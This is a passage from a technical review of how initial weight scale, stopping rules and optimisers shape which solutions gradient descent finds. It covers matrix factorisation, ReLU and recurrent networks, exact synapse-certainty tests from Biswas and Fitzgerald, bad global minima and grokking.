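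*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) shows that, under some assumptions, gradient flow from infinitesimal weights is equivalent to a greedy search that starts with a rank-1 matrix and raises the rank only when needed to fit the data. The paper also gives counterexamples to the nuclear-norm conjecture. This evidence favours rank over norms as the general description of which solutions gradient descent prefers, though the two often agree.

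Bounding the weights when sampling does not reproduce the low-rank bias. In the two-by-two example, a tight bound would exclude the solutions that half of the runs approach. A researcher also cannot assume that an ensemble trained from small initial weights contains the acceptable models with the smallest weights.

### A hidden layer of threshold neurons

Small initial weights can limit a hidden layer of threshold neurons to a finite number of functions, out of infinitely many. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, trained a network of 200 hidden neurons to pass through five points, with outputs 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 at x = −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. When the initial weights were small, the network usually joined the points with straight lines. The learned curve changed as they multiplied the same random weights by factors from 0.8 down to 0.2, and its pieces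 looked straight at factors of 0.1 and below.

Infinitely many other functions fit the same points. For example, three threshold neurons can add

c × [max(0, x − 0.25) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.75)]

to the output. This is a triangular bump between 0 and 1 that equals zero at all five training inputs, so any value of c leaves the training error unchanged.

The early phase of training, before the error begins to fall, prevents such bumps. While all weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero and the errors are nearly constant. The gradient then turns each neuron in a direction that depends on which training inputs activate it and on the sign of its outgoing weight. Neurons that share both rotate towards the same direction. By the time their weights are large enough to affect the output, the neurons have gathered along a few directions set by the data, so a network with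 200 neurons behaves like one with only a handful.

Maennel and colleagues prove that in the limit of small initial weights, gradient flow converges to one of finitely many functions, whatever the network's width. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer trained without early stopping, and it excludes a set of starting points with probability zero. For K training inputs on a line, each of these functions is piecewise linear with at most 2K + 1 kinks.

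Some of these functions do not fit the data. If all required outputs are positive and all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, every neuron that survives the early phase points in the same direction. The network can then represent only what a single neuron could, and its error may stay well above the tolerance. With small but finite initial weights, a few neurons still point in other directions when the error begins to fall, and they can grow later. Maennel and colleagues model this by adding neurons one at a time. The models in a practical ensemble are therefore simple for the reason given by the theorem, but they need not be among the functions it lists.

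### A recurrent network that remembers a number

The recurrent case can be worked out almost completely for a simple memory task. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan consider N linear neurons whose activity x follows

dx/dt = −x + Wx + b·(input), with output c·x

where b contains the input weights, W the recurrent weights and c the output weights. The network receives a brief pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. Nothing constrains its output at other times. The task is therefore a single equation,

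c · e^((W − I)τ) b = 1

where I is the identity matrix, for N² + 2N adjustable weights. A network of 100 neurons has 10,200 of them.

If all weights start small, the output after the delay is close to zero. To leading order, with k standing for a positive constant that includes the learning rate, gradient flow over training time t′ then gives

db/dt′ = k c, dc/dt′ = k b, dW/dt′ = kτ c bᵀ

The first two equations make the sum b + c grow exponentially and the difference b − c shrink. Both vectors therefore align with a common direction, r, which is the direction of b + c at the start. The recurrent weights grow only by multiples of c bᵀ, which soon means multiples of r rᵀ, a matrix of rank 1. After this phase, three numbers describe the network:

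W ≈ w r rᵀ, b ≈ β r, c ≈ γ r

Qian and Pehlevan assume that the input and output weights start with equal lengths, so β = γ throughout. The requirement becomes β² e^((w − 1)τ) = 1, which still has infinitely many solutions. The full training equations select one. They change w at τ/2 times the rate at which they change β², so w − τβ²/2 never changes. From a small start this quantity is close to zero, which gives

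w = τβ²/2

For a delay of τ = 1, the two conditions give w ≈ 0.69 and β ≈ 1.17. At τ = 2 they give w = 1 and β = 1, and the activity stays constant after the pulse. For longer delays, w exceeds 1 (w ≈ 1.14 at τ = 4) and the activity grows without limit. To prevent this, Qian and Pehlevan hold w at 1 once it reaches 1, and β then also converges to 1. The result for these longer delays is the stable solution with the smallest weights, approached as w tends to 1 from below.

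Only the direction r differs between runs. Rotating the coordinates of a linear network turns one direction into any other without changing the output, so 1,000 runs would all find the same mechanism. The runs would miss other solutions. An easy alternative at τ = 1 has no recurrent connections. With W = 0 and b = c = 1.65 r, the pulse decays, and larger input and output weights compensate. Other solutions send the signal through a long chain of neurons, and those matter for the question of what brains do. The derivation applies to linear neurons, one remembered number and one fixed delay. It does not show how small the weights must be in a nonlinear network on a harder task.

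### Lazy training at large scale

With large initial weights, learning changes each weight only slightly relative to its starting size. Suppose one path in the diagonal network has to reach u² − v² = 1. Gradient flow keeps the product uv constant. From u = v = 10, training ends at about (10.025, 9.975), a change of 0.25% in each weight. From u = v = 0.1, it ends at about (1, 0.01), so u grows tenfold and v shrinks tenfold. Theorists call the first regime lazy, or the kernel regime, and the second rich, or feature learning.

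When the weights barely move, the output changes almost linearly with them, so the theory of a single linear layer applies again. In effect, the network has fixed features, set by its initial weights, and training only recombines them. Training reaches the solution nearest to the starting function, using a measure of distance that also depends on the initial weights. Anything the data do not constrain stays close to its random initial value.

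Larger initial weights can widen an ensemble considerably. Woodworth and colleagues completed 10 × 10 tables of rank 1 from 60 randomly chosen entries. With small weights, training recovered the original table, so all 100 entries would barely vary across an ensemble of such runs. With large weights, the 40 unknown entries kept their initial values, so they would vary freely from run to run. The transition came where σ² times the width of the factorisation was about 1. By that rule, it lies near σ = 0.3 at a width of 10 and near σ = 0.03 at a width of 1,000, so weights that count as small in a narrow network may be large in a wide one.

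The wider ensemble is also biased. In Woodworth and colleagues' experiments on networks with one input and 10,000 hidden threshold neurons, small initial weights gave straight lines between the data points, while large ones gave smooth curves resembling cubic splines. The form of those curves depended on the relative scale of the two layers. Functions with sharp bumps between the points also fit the data, but neither small nor large initial weights favour them.

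For 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, the formula for the diagonal network gives two positive weights at every initial scale, as long as u_i and v_i start equal, because sinh preserves signs. If acceptable weight vectors have length at most 2, the exact solutions run from (0, 2) to (1.6, −1.2), and w₂ is negative on 37.5% of that segment. Runs that start with u_i and v_i equal never reach that part, even if we combine runs from many scales.

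Runs are also spread unevenly within the reachable part. If each input's starting value comes from a bell curve, about 27% of runs in the limit of large scale end with w₂ between 0 and 0.1, a range that makes up 3% of the segment. Raising the scale produces a spread of solutions instead of a single point, but the shape of that spread depends on the network's parametrisation and the distribution of its initial weights.

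In practice, initial weights usually lie between the two limits. Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initial weights put their networks just outside the lazy regime. They trained networks with 5,000 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, and every network classified all the training images correctly. Test error was about 1.4% for scales up to twice the standard one and about 2.4% for scales at least fifty times as large. According to Zhang and colleagues, the plateaus become shorter and less distinct at intermediate scales, but networks still learn solutions of roughly increasing complexity.

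### Noise, adaptive optimisers and weight decay

All four results assume gradient flow without noise or a penalty on the weights. Gradient flow conserves certain quantities, which makes the final weights depend on the initial ones, but practical training can remove this dependence. In the two-weight network from the beginning of this section, u² − v² stays constant. If the required product is 1, a start at (0.1, 0.1) leads to (1, 1), while a start at (2, 0.1) leads to about (2.06, 0.49). Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, makes u² − v² shrink exponentially toward zero, so both runs end up near (1, 1).

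*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) compares how fast different training methods break the conservation law. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and the resulting noise breaks the law at a rate proportional to η²/B per step, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. The rate is proportional to λη for weight decay of strength λ, and to η for adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's step. The paper proves these rates for linear networks and uses them as a guide for deeper ones.

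They then trained nine-layer image classifiers from initial scales between 0.1 and 2.5. Under stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate and batches of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training data. The gap barely changed when they extended training from 300 to 5,000 epochs, or passes through the data. It was 4.3 points with Adam, and it disappeared with a standard recipe that combined a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation.

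In these experiments, the adaptive methods brought runs from different initial scales towards a common range of weight sizes, which may well make an ensemble narrower. A method whose results do not depend on the initial scale therefore does not necessarily sample more of the acceptable models.

Stepwise learning also depends on the optimiser. Muon is a recent method that takes steps of similar size in the different directions of a weight matrix. When it uses all the data at each step, it learns features in parallel. With small batches, noise dominates the weak gradients, so the average step becomes roughly proportional to the true gradient and features again appear one after another. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) derive this for deep linear models in *From Parallel to Sequential*.

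One noisy method does have a known target. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, analyse gradient descent with weight decay and independent random noise added to every weight. Run for long enough, it samples weights with probability proportional to

exp(−error/T − Σ_i w_i²/(2G))

where T depends on the strength of the noise and G sets the typical size of the weights. This is an explicit reference distribution, with a gradual penalty on error in place of a sharp tolerance and a preference for small weights in place of a bound. The initial scale no longer matters once the process has converged. Ordinary batch noise is only a crude approximation to the independent noise that this result requires, so the formula does not give the proportions of an ensemble trained in the usual way.

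## Trained ensembles compared with an exactly known solution set

Measuring how well an ensemble covers the acceptable set requires knowing that set independently. Biswas and Fitzgerald derived it exactly for networks of threshold neurons with known steady activity, then compared it with random samples and with thousands of trained networks. They wanted to predict connections in a brain from recordings of its activity, and they ran the simulations to test those predictions. Because the full set is known, the simulations also give evidence about how gradient descent samples it.

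### One problem per neuron

The networks contain input neurons, whose activity depends only on the stimulus, and driven neurons, which receive signals from the inputs and from one another. The activity of a driven neuron moves towards its summed input, or towards zero if that sum is negative. For each stimulus, the experimenter waits until the activity settles and then records every neuron. A driven neuron with activity y is in a steady state when

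y = max(0, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_N z_N)

where z₁ to z_N are the recorded activities of the N neurons that connect to it. Some of those neurons are themselves driven and depend on the rest of the network, but the recording already contains their activity. The only unknowns are the neuron's own incoming weights, so the equations for different neurons have no unknowns in common. A network with seven input neurons and four driven neurons, none connected to itself, has 40 weights, which one can find as four separate sets of ten.

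This separation is exact only at zero error. If one driven neuron deviates from its required activity, the neurons it connects to receive different inputs and their equations change. The equations also don't require the steady state to be stable, so the set includes weights for which a small disturbance would move the activity away from that state. Biswas and Fitzgerald mention restricting the set to stable states as a possible refinement.

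Suppose the recording covers P stimuli, where P is at most the number of incoming weights N, and no stimulus pattern is a linear combination of the others. The neuron's summed input for each pattern, η, is then a coordinate along one direction in weight space. As with the two-weight neuron, that direction is constrained (η = y) if the neuron responds with activity y, and semi-constrained (η ≤ 0) if it stays silent. The remaining N − P directions are unconstrained.

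These rules generate every exact solution without a search. One picks a number at or below zero for each silent stimulus and any number for each unconstrained direction, then inverts a matrix to convert the coordinates into weights.

### When a connection is certain

A synapse is certain if its weight is nonzero and has the same sign in every solution within the weight bound W. Biswas and Fitzgerald derived an exact test of certainty for the case where the patterns are orthonormal, meaning that they all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

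For such patterns, the weight from a given sending neuron is a sum over all the directions. Each coordinate η enters the sum in proportion to the sending neuron's activity in that pattern. The constrained directions contribute a fixed amount, y·e_y, where y is now the length of the vector of target responses (the square root of their summed squares) and e_y is a normalised correlation between the sending neuron and the target. If e_y is positive, the weight can reach zero only if the other directions subtract y·e_y. The weight bound limits the combined length of those other coordinates to √(W² − y²), so the most they can subtract is

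√(W² − y²) · √(e_s*² + e_u²)

The synapse is certain when this amount is smaller than y·|e_y|. Solving for y gives the critical response:

y_cr = W · √( (e_s*² + e_u²) / (e_y² + e_s*² + e_u²) )

If y exceeds y_cr, the synapse exists in every solution and its sign is the sign of e_y. The three quantities come directly from the recordings:

- e_y is the sum, over patterns, of the sending neuron's activity times the target's response, divided by y.
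- e_s*² is the sum of the sending neuron's squared activity over certain silent patterns, namely those in which its activity has the same sign as e_y. Going by the correlation, the sending neuron should have promoted a response there, and the threshold hides how far below zero the target's summed input was.
- e_u² is 1 minus the sum of the sending neuron's squared activity over all recorded patterns. It is large when the neuron was only weakly active, so that the recordings say little about its effect.

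For example, suppose a target neuron has four inputs and three recorded patterns, and responds only to the first pattern. One of its inputs has activity 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4 in the three patterns (the model allows negative activity in input neurons), so e_y = 0.6. Of the other two patterns, only the second counts towards e_s*², because its activity is positive, like e_y. This gives e_s*² = 0.5² = 0.25. The squares of the three activities add up to 0.77, so e_u² = 1 − 0.77 = 0.23. With W = 1, the critical response is √(0.48/0.84), or about 0.756.

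At y = 0.8, the weight is at least 0.06 in every solution. At y = 0.7, it is 0.42 if the semi-constrained and unconstrained coordinates are zero, but other choices within the bound bring it down to −0.07. A linear neuron has no semi-constrained directions, so e_s* drops out of the formula and the critical response falls to 0.624. Someone who modelled this neuron as linear would therefore wrongly call the synapse certain at y = 0.7.

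The weight bound of a real brain is usually unknown. For a given response, one can instead solve the formula for the largest bound at which each synapse is still certain, here 0.926 for y = 0.7. Biswas and Fitzgerald suggest ranking synapses by this number. Whatever the true bound is, the certain synapses are at the top of the list. For correlated patterns, they give only a conservative version of the test. *Tensor formalism for predicting synaptic connections with ensemble modeling or optimization* (Biswas, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the exact approach to such patterns.

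### How a larger tolerance opens new directions

Noisy recordings require an error tolerance, ε, above zero. ε is the largest allowed distance between the required and actual responses, measured as the square root of the total squared error. The first topological transition occurs when ε reaches the neuron's weakest required response. The neuron may then stay silent for that stimulus, which turns a constrained direction into a semi-constrained one.

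Suppose a neuron with three inputs must respond with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 to three orthonormal patterns, with W = 1. Just below ε = 0.3, the first coordinate has to be positive. At ε = 0.3, it can suddenly go down to −0.69. The second coordinate can become negative in the same way at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5, the two new regions of solutions join, because √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 and the neuron can therefore be silent for both of the first two patterns at once. The third coordinate can become negative at ε = 0.6. If the third response were 0.45 instead, this would happen before the first two regions joined.

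These jumps change which models are possible more abruptly than they change the set's volume. The new region is only a line at ε = 0.3 and about 1% of the set's volume at ε = 0.301, but a claim about every acceptable model can become false as soon as the line appears.

The proportions in a trained ensemble also jump. As with the two-weight neuron, half of all runs from small random weights never learn to respond to the first stimulus. At ε = 0.299, the ensemble excludes all of these runs. At ε = 0.301, it includes those that learn the other two responses, and they make up half of the ensemble. This gives their region of the solution set far too much weight, and the runs cover only its edge because they stay close to zero along the new direction.

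Biswas and Fitzgerald also conclude that a model deep inside such a region cannot reach a lower error by small training steps, because the region disappears at lower error and following the slope does not lead out of it. They suggest that this may partly explain why the choice of initial weights matters so much in machine learning.

A positive tolerance also raises the critical response needed for certainty. Biswas and Fitzgerald have no exact formula for the increased value, but they derived upper and lower bounds. For the synapse in the four-input example, a tolerance of 0.1 raises the critical response from 0.756 to between 0.856 and 0.874. If the tolerance allows one or more responses to be silent, they calculate the bounds for each relevant combination and use the largest.

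### Testing the formula with random weights

Biswas and Fitzgerald ran their first test without training, because gradient descent might find a biased set of solutions and so test the theory incompletely. Their network had three input neurons and three driven neurons. Each driven neuron had three incoming weights and two orthonormal patterns to satisfy. For the neuron that received only external inputs, they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1 and kept every weight vector with an error below 0.01 and a length of at most 1.

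They repeated this for many input patterns and for response sizes from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each setting took five to ten million trial vectors and yielded between 200 and 40,000 solutions. For each set of patterns, they noted the largest response size at which the chosen weight was still positive in some solutions and negative in others.

The trial vectors fill a cube that contains every weight vector within the bound, so the accepted vectors sample the acceptable set uniformly by volume. Repeated training does not provide an explicit reference distribution like this one.

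The largest response at which solutions had both signs matched the theoretical curve in every case, apart from small overshoots that the nonzero error limit explains. Solutions with both signs well above y_cr would have contradicted the formula's prediction that the synapse's sign is certain there. Finding only one sign well below y_cr would have suggested that the formula sets y_cr too high and that the exceptions it predicts do not exist.

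The simulations matched the formula for both signs of the sending neuron's activity in the silent pattern. This was a demanding test because the critical response depends on that sign. For example, suppose e_y² is ½ and the silent pattern and the unrecorded direction account for ¼ each. The critical response is then 0.577 if the activity in the silent pattern has the opposite sign to e_y, and 0.707 if it has the same sign.

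Near the critical response, solutions with the opposite sign are rare even in a fair sample. In the second of these cases, they make up about 0.3% of exact solutions at y = 0.70. A sample of 200 would miss all of them about half the time, while a sample of 40,000 would contain more than 100. Screening few solutions can therefore make the estimated critical response slightly too low, whereas the error limit can make it slightly too high.

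For the neurons with recurrent inputs, Biswas and Fitzgerald also simulated the activity over time, checked that it settled near the required values, and collected at least 50 solutions per setting. They focused on a neuron's connection to itself. When neurons connect to themselves and all patterns are orthonormal, no other connection can be certain at W = 1. The self-connection was positive in every solution wherever the formula predicted it would be.

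Random screening in these simulations missed the networks that lack another connection onto the same neuron. For that connection, the response exactly equals the critical value at every setting, so the weight can be zero but never negative. All the sampled weights had the same sign, which made the connection look certain even though a network without it also works. As Biswas and Fitzgerald explain, a weight drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly zero, so more draws would not help. To find such a network, one has to set the weight to zero and solve for the others.

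Random screening also quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. A rough volume estimate suggests that, at y = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.1, a neuron with six inputs would need billions of draws to yield 100,000 solutions. With 100 inputs, only about one draw in 10⁷⁰ from the cube would satisfy the weight bound. Drawing only from within the bound avoids this loss, but each constrained direction still reduces the share of draws that pass.

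### Gradient descent on a six-input neuron

For larger problems, Biswas and Fitzgerald used gradient descent. They generated 102 random configurations of a neuron with six inputs and five orthonormal patterns, two of which required a response. Each configuration had two constrained directions, three semi-constrained and one unconstrained. They made one of the two responses very small, so that a tolerance of 0.1 would create one new semi-constrained direction.

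For each configuration and response size, they collected 100,000 weight vectors. Each run started at a random distance between 0 and 1 from the origin, in a random direction, and stopped once the error fell below 0.1. As before, they noted the largest response at which a chosen synapse still took both signs across the sample.

They compared this number with three predictions. The upper bound from the full theory exceeded it in all 102 configurations. A version that ignored the new direction opened by the tolerance and a linear version that ignored the threshold both often failed. In those cases, the ensemble contained networks in which the synapse had the opposite sign at response sizes where, according to the simpler theory, its sign was certain.

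These counterexamples refute the simpler theories no matter how biased the search was. The full theory's success is weaker evidence, because a biased ensemble might have missed the networks that would violate its predictions.

In this case, though, the theory also provides a check on coverage. Below the lower bound on the critical response, networks with the opposite sign must exist. Most of the largest mixed-sign responses lay close to that bound, so gradient descent kept finding such networks almost up to the point where the theory stops guaranteeing them. The ensembles reached the part of the solution set that mattered for this claim, but the test doesn't show that they sampled it in the right proportion.

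The wide range of starting points probably explains much of this success. The effect is easy to calculate for the four-input neuron at y = 0.7. Its synapse is certain under the linear theory, but the synapse's weight can be negative. The table gives the share of exact solutions within the bound W = 1 in which this weight is negative.

| How the solutions arise | Share with a negative weight |
|---|---|
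| Equal weight per unit volume | 1% |
| Gradient descent, starting length uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5% |
| Gradient descent, each starting weight with σ = 0.1 | below 10⁻⁷ % |

The second row assumes that all starting directions are equally likely. An ensemble of 100,000 such runs would contain about 500 counterexamples to the linear theory. With σ = 0.1, an ensemble of the same size would almost certainly contain none, so the linear theory would appear to pass.

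The stopping rule probably helped as well, because stopping early pushed the ensemble towards networks that were more likely to violate a claim of certainty. Runs that start near zero end while all their responses are still too small by the same proportion. Weaker responses make the sign of a synapse harder to determine, and Biswas and Fitzgerald obtained their lower bound from this kind of shortfall.

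### Larger neurons

The next question was whether certain synapses remain common as the number of inputs grows. For typical orthonormal patterns at zero error, Biswas and Fitzgerald estimate that the share of certain synapses is

1 − e^(−C/(S + 2U))

where C, S and U are the numbers of constrained, semi-constrained and unconstrained directions. The share depends only on the ratios between these numbers, so it should stay constant as the neuron grows. If a quarter of the directions are constrained and the rest are semi-constrained, it is about 28%. If half of the directions are unconstrained and the others divide equally between the two remaining kinds, it is about 18%.

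Biswas and Fitzgerald tested this on random configurations with 4 to 100 inputs. The number of certain synapses did grow in proportion to the number of inputs, but the fitted shares were 16% and 7%. They expected the estimate to be only approximate, because it assumes typical values for the correlations and treats all achievable responses as equally likely.

They also trained one network for each configuration, and every synapse that was certain according to the theory had the predicted sign. Of the tests, this one gives the weakest evidence about all solutions, because a single network can reveal a false claim only if it happens to be one of the exceptions, and the numbers above show how rare exceptions can be.

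### Thousands of recurrent networks

The last test used a recurrent network with seven input neurons and four driven neurons, none connected to itself. Biswas and Fitzgerald chose one driven neuron as the target, which had ten incoming weights and eight patterns to satisfy. This gave three constrained, five semi-constrained and two unconstrained directions. They trained about 4,500 networks for one random configuration and found qualitatively similar results for several others.

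To save time, they first trained each driven neuron as if the others were already at their required activity. They then ran the complete network for about 600 simulated milliseconds and measured how far its final activity was from the target. The root-mean-square error per driven neuron ranged from about 0.017 to 0.25.

As the theory predicts, the trained networks spread out along the negative side of the semi-constrained direction that Biswas and Fitzgerald plotted and stayed in a narrower range along the constrained direction. But most fell below the theoretical value of the constrained coordinate. Biswas and Fitzgerald attribute this to training that started with small weights and stopped at nonzero error. The single-layer theory predicts this shortfall.

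A uniform sample of this acceptable set would also show a shortfall. The target's required response vector has length 0.79, and the weight bound is 1, so stronger responses leave less room for the other seven coordinates. A response length of 0.69 leaves them about 25 times as much volume as a length of 0.89. Most of the acceptable set, measured by volume, therefore lies below the theoretical value. Gradient descent produces the shortfall for a different reason, and only a comparison with a uniform sample could show whether its shortfall is too large.

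Not all of the initial weights were small. Biswas and Fitzgerald started the weights among the non-target neurons between −7 and 7, so their remark about small weights must refer to the target neuron. They checked the weight bound only for that neuron, because its certainty conditions don't depend on any other weights. Other parts of the networks probably exceeded the bound.

None of the 4,500 networks violated the full theory's predictions about certain synapses. The number of such predictions fell as the error grew, as expected. The linear theory's predictions were usually correct too, but some networks contradicted them. The ensemble was therefore diverse enough to expose at least one false theory, which makes finding no violations of the full theory more informative.

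This is still weaker support than the random screen gave. Biswas and Fitzgerald did not measure how close to the critical response these networks could still produce both signs, so coverage was not checked as it was for six inputs. The theory is also only approximate for recurrent networks with error, because it assumes that the total error is spread evenly over the driven neurons. A network could instead have most of its error in the target and little in the others. Such a network could violate a prediction while staying within the overall tolerance, but training that reduces each neuron's error separately to the same limit is unlikely to find it.

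## Experiments that vary the initial scale or the stopping rule

For most networks, nobody can calculate the set of acceptable models and compare an ensemble with it. Researchers can still keep the task and architecture fixed, change the initial scale or the stopping rule, and check whether the new models differ from the old ones.

### Recurrent networks from small and large initial weights

In *KPFlow*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) trained gated recurrent networks (GRUs), which learn how much of their previous activity to keep, on four related tasks at once. In every task, the network receives a direction as its stimulus. It must report that direction in the two "pro" tasks and the opposite direction in the two "anti" tasks. One task of each pair removes the stimulus before the response, so the network has to remember it, and the other leaves it on.

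A network could organise its activity by whether a task is pro or anti, or by whether it requires memory. To see which, Hazelden and colleagues presented the same stimuli in all four tasks and compared the networks' activity across tasks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activity patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They first trained 20 networks with an initial scale of g = 1. In all 20, the two pro tasks came to produce similar activity, as did the two anti tasks.

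They then trained 500 networks with g between 0 and 10, and all of them learned the tasks. Up to about g = 6, the networks again separated pro from anti. Above that, the organisation was less predictable, and more of the tasks shared activity patterns. The networks with large g show that the tasks don't require a pro/anti organisation, though someone who had seen only the first 20 networks might have concluded that they do.

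Hazelden and colleagues suggest that at small g, the training updates for similar tasks point in similar directions, so those tasks end up sharing activity. At large g, the untrained network is chaotic, and the early updates were less aligned. They regard both explanations as hypotheses and caution that cosine similarity doesn't show whether tasks share fixed points, the activity states that persist without input.

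Other properties changed less. In a separate experiment, they trained 500 simpler recurrent networks on one of the memory tasks, with the initial scale g ranging from 0 to 3. The trained networks typically stored the direction on a ring of fixed points whatever g was, but their activity occupied more dimensions when g was large.

Huang and colleagues varied a number γ, dividing the network's output by γ and multiplying the learning rate by γ. Increasing γ has an effect similar to reducing the initial scale. In the two-weight network with output uv, dividing the output by γ is the same, apart from training speed, as dividing both initial weights by √γ. The correspondence holds only roughly for recurrent networks of tanh neurons.

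They trained 50 networks for each value of γ on each of four tasks, which involved memory, comparison, rhythm generation and navigation. Each run ended three epochs after its training error reached a fixed threshold. They then measured how much the networks differed at three levels:

- For weights, they used the distance between reordered weight matrices, as in their comparison of easier and harder tasks.
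- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts how each network's activity changes over time, and compared the rules after allowing for rotations.
- For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or of its delay and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.

As γ increased, the networks' dynamics became more alike, but their weights differed more and their errors on longer trials varied more. Raising the initial scale (a smaller γ) to get more varied dynamics might therefore make behaviour on unfamiliar inputs less varied. The behavioural result is the hardest to interpret because networks with a large γ also made larger errors on average, and larger errors usually have a larger spread.

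Differences in final training error are unlikely to explain these trends. Within each condition, the standard deviation of that error was 3.5% to 13.4% of its mean, and it did not rise or fall consistently with γ. Using larger networks at fixed γ also narrowed the ensemble at all three levels, as did penalising either the rank of the recurrent weights or their absolute size.

### A start that leads to poor solutions

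Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained image classifiers from deliberately bad initial weights instead of random ones. To produce these weights, they made several copies of each training image, blanked out some pixels, gave every copy a random label and trained the network to memorise those labels. They then trained the network as usual on the correct labels.

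They compared this start with a random one on four datasets and four architectures, with five runs per setup. The table gives test accuracies for ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% for both starts in every row.

| Training method | Random start | Start from memorised random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
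| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With a weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and a weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

With the plain method, the two starts gave models that fitted the training images equally well but differed by 29 percentage points on new ones. Das and colleagues later found a gap of similar size by changing only the scale of random initial weights.

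The plain method changed the bad initial weights only slightly. The distance between the initial and final weights was about 21% of the length of the final weight vector, compared with 95% from a random start. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the method repairing the memorising network just enough to fit the correct labels.

The poor models belong to the acceptable set if the tolerance applies to training error, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but not if it applies to error on new data. A bound on the weights could also exclude them, because the reported distances imply that the poor solution's weight vector is at least nine times as long as that of the solution reached from the same starting point with augmentation, a weight penalty and momentum together.

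*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) later showed that training can leave a memorising solution even after the training error reaches zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent stops there because, once the network fits every example, the slope and the noise from random batches both vanish. The experiment kept the weights moving by randomly changing some labels during training. From a memorising start with 48% test accuracy, this method came within 1% of the accuracy that ordinary training reaches from random weights. When training stops can therefore matter even among models with no training error.

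### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later. This delay is called grokking. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) credits its discovery to Power and colleagues, who reported it in 2022 for small algorithmic tasks.

The diagonal network from the theory of multi-layer networks can reproduce the effect. Its weights are w_i = u_i² − v_i², and all the u_i and v_i start at the same value σ. Suppose the training data require 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, while the true rule is w = (1, 0), so only the first input matters. With weight decay of strength λ, training follows

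du_i/dt = m x_i u_i − λu_i and dv_i/dt = −m x_i v_i − λv_i

where m is the amount by which the output falls short and x = (2, 1). The terms with m cancel in the product u_i v_i, which leaves

u_i v_i = σ² e^(−2λt)

A run without weight decay would have this product if it had started at the smaller scale σe^(−λt). So once the network fits the data, its weights are close to the solution that such a run would reach. As training continues, the network moves through the solutions reached from smaller and smaller initial scales.

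The table shows this for σ = 1 and λ = 0.001. The last column gives the expected squared error on new, independent inputs with mean zero and variance 1.

| Training time | Equivalent initial scale | w₂ | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| 700 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 2,300 | 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.012 |
| 4,600 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

By time 0.3, the output is within 0.01 of its target, and it stays there. With a tolerance of 0.01, every row therefore describes an acceptable model. Stopping each run when it reaches the tolerance would produce an ensemble containing only models that use both inputs, while stopping at time 4,600 would produce one containing only models that nearly ignore the second input. The models within each ensemble would agree with one another.

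A smaller initial scale removes most of the delay. From σ = 0.1, the network fits the data in less than 2 units of time, and w₂ is already about 0.1. The time needed to reach an equivalent scale s is ln(σ/s)/λ, so it grows with the logarithm of the initial scale and is inversely proportional to the weight decay.

Larger networks show a similar pattern. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argued that generalisation is delayed because the network first fits the data with its initial features and only later learns better ones. They argued that the delay requires a lazy start, initial features that suit the task poorly, and an intermediate amount of data. With too little data the network never generalises, and with plenty the training and test errors fall together.

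*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analysed mathematically how training quickly reaches the lazy solution and then drifts slowly to the rich one. According to the paper, the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp without weight decay.

### How the initial scale affects the delay

*Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking outside algorithmic tasks by enlarging the initial weights. In one experiment with 1,000 training examples, grokking was weak at six times the standard scale and absent at the standard scale. In another with 200 examples, three times the standard scale was enough to produce grokking. More data reduced or removed the effect even when the initial weights were large.

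Later researchers have varied the initial scale to produce or prevent grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) trains a three-layer network on handwritten digits at six times the standard scale to produce grokking, and at the standard scale for comparison. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) explains that the size of the weights relative to the target outputs determines whether a network starts in the lazy regime. Shrinking the initial weights or enlarging the targets can therefore remove the delay in generalization.

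It is less clear whether the size of the weights directly causes the delay. *Omnigrok* argued that networks generalise when their weights are small and that weight decay makes them small. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) tested this by first measuring the length of the weight vector when grokking occurred, which was similar across runs. Further runs kept the length fixed at different multiples of that value throughout training. The length affected how long grokking took, but the weights did not have to cross a fixed threshold.

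Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, points out that rescaling the weights also rescales the outputs that the network converts into probabilities. Larger outputs push those probabilities towards 0 or 1, where the training signal becomes weak. Truong held the length of the weights fixed and changed only the output scale, which reproduced the full range of delays. Restoring the original output scale removed 83% of the extra delay in one modular arithmetic task and 89% in another.

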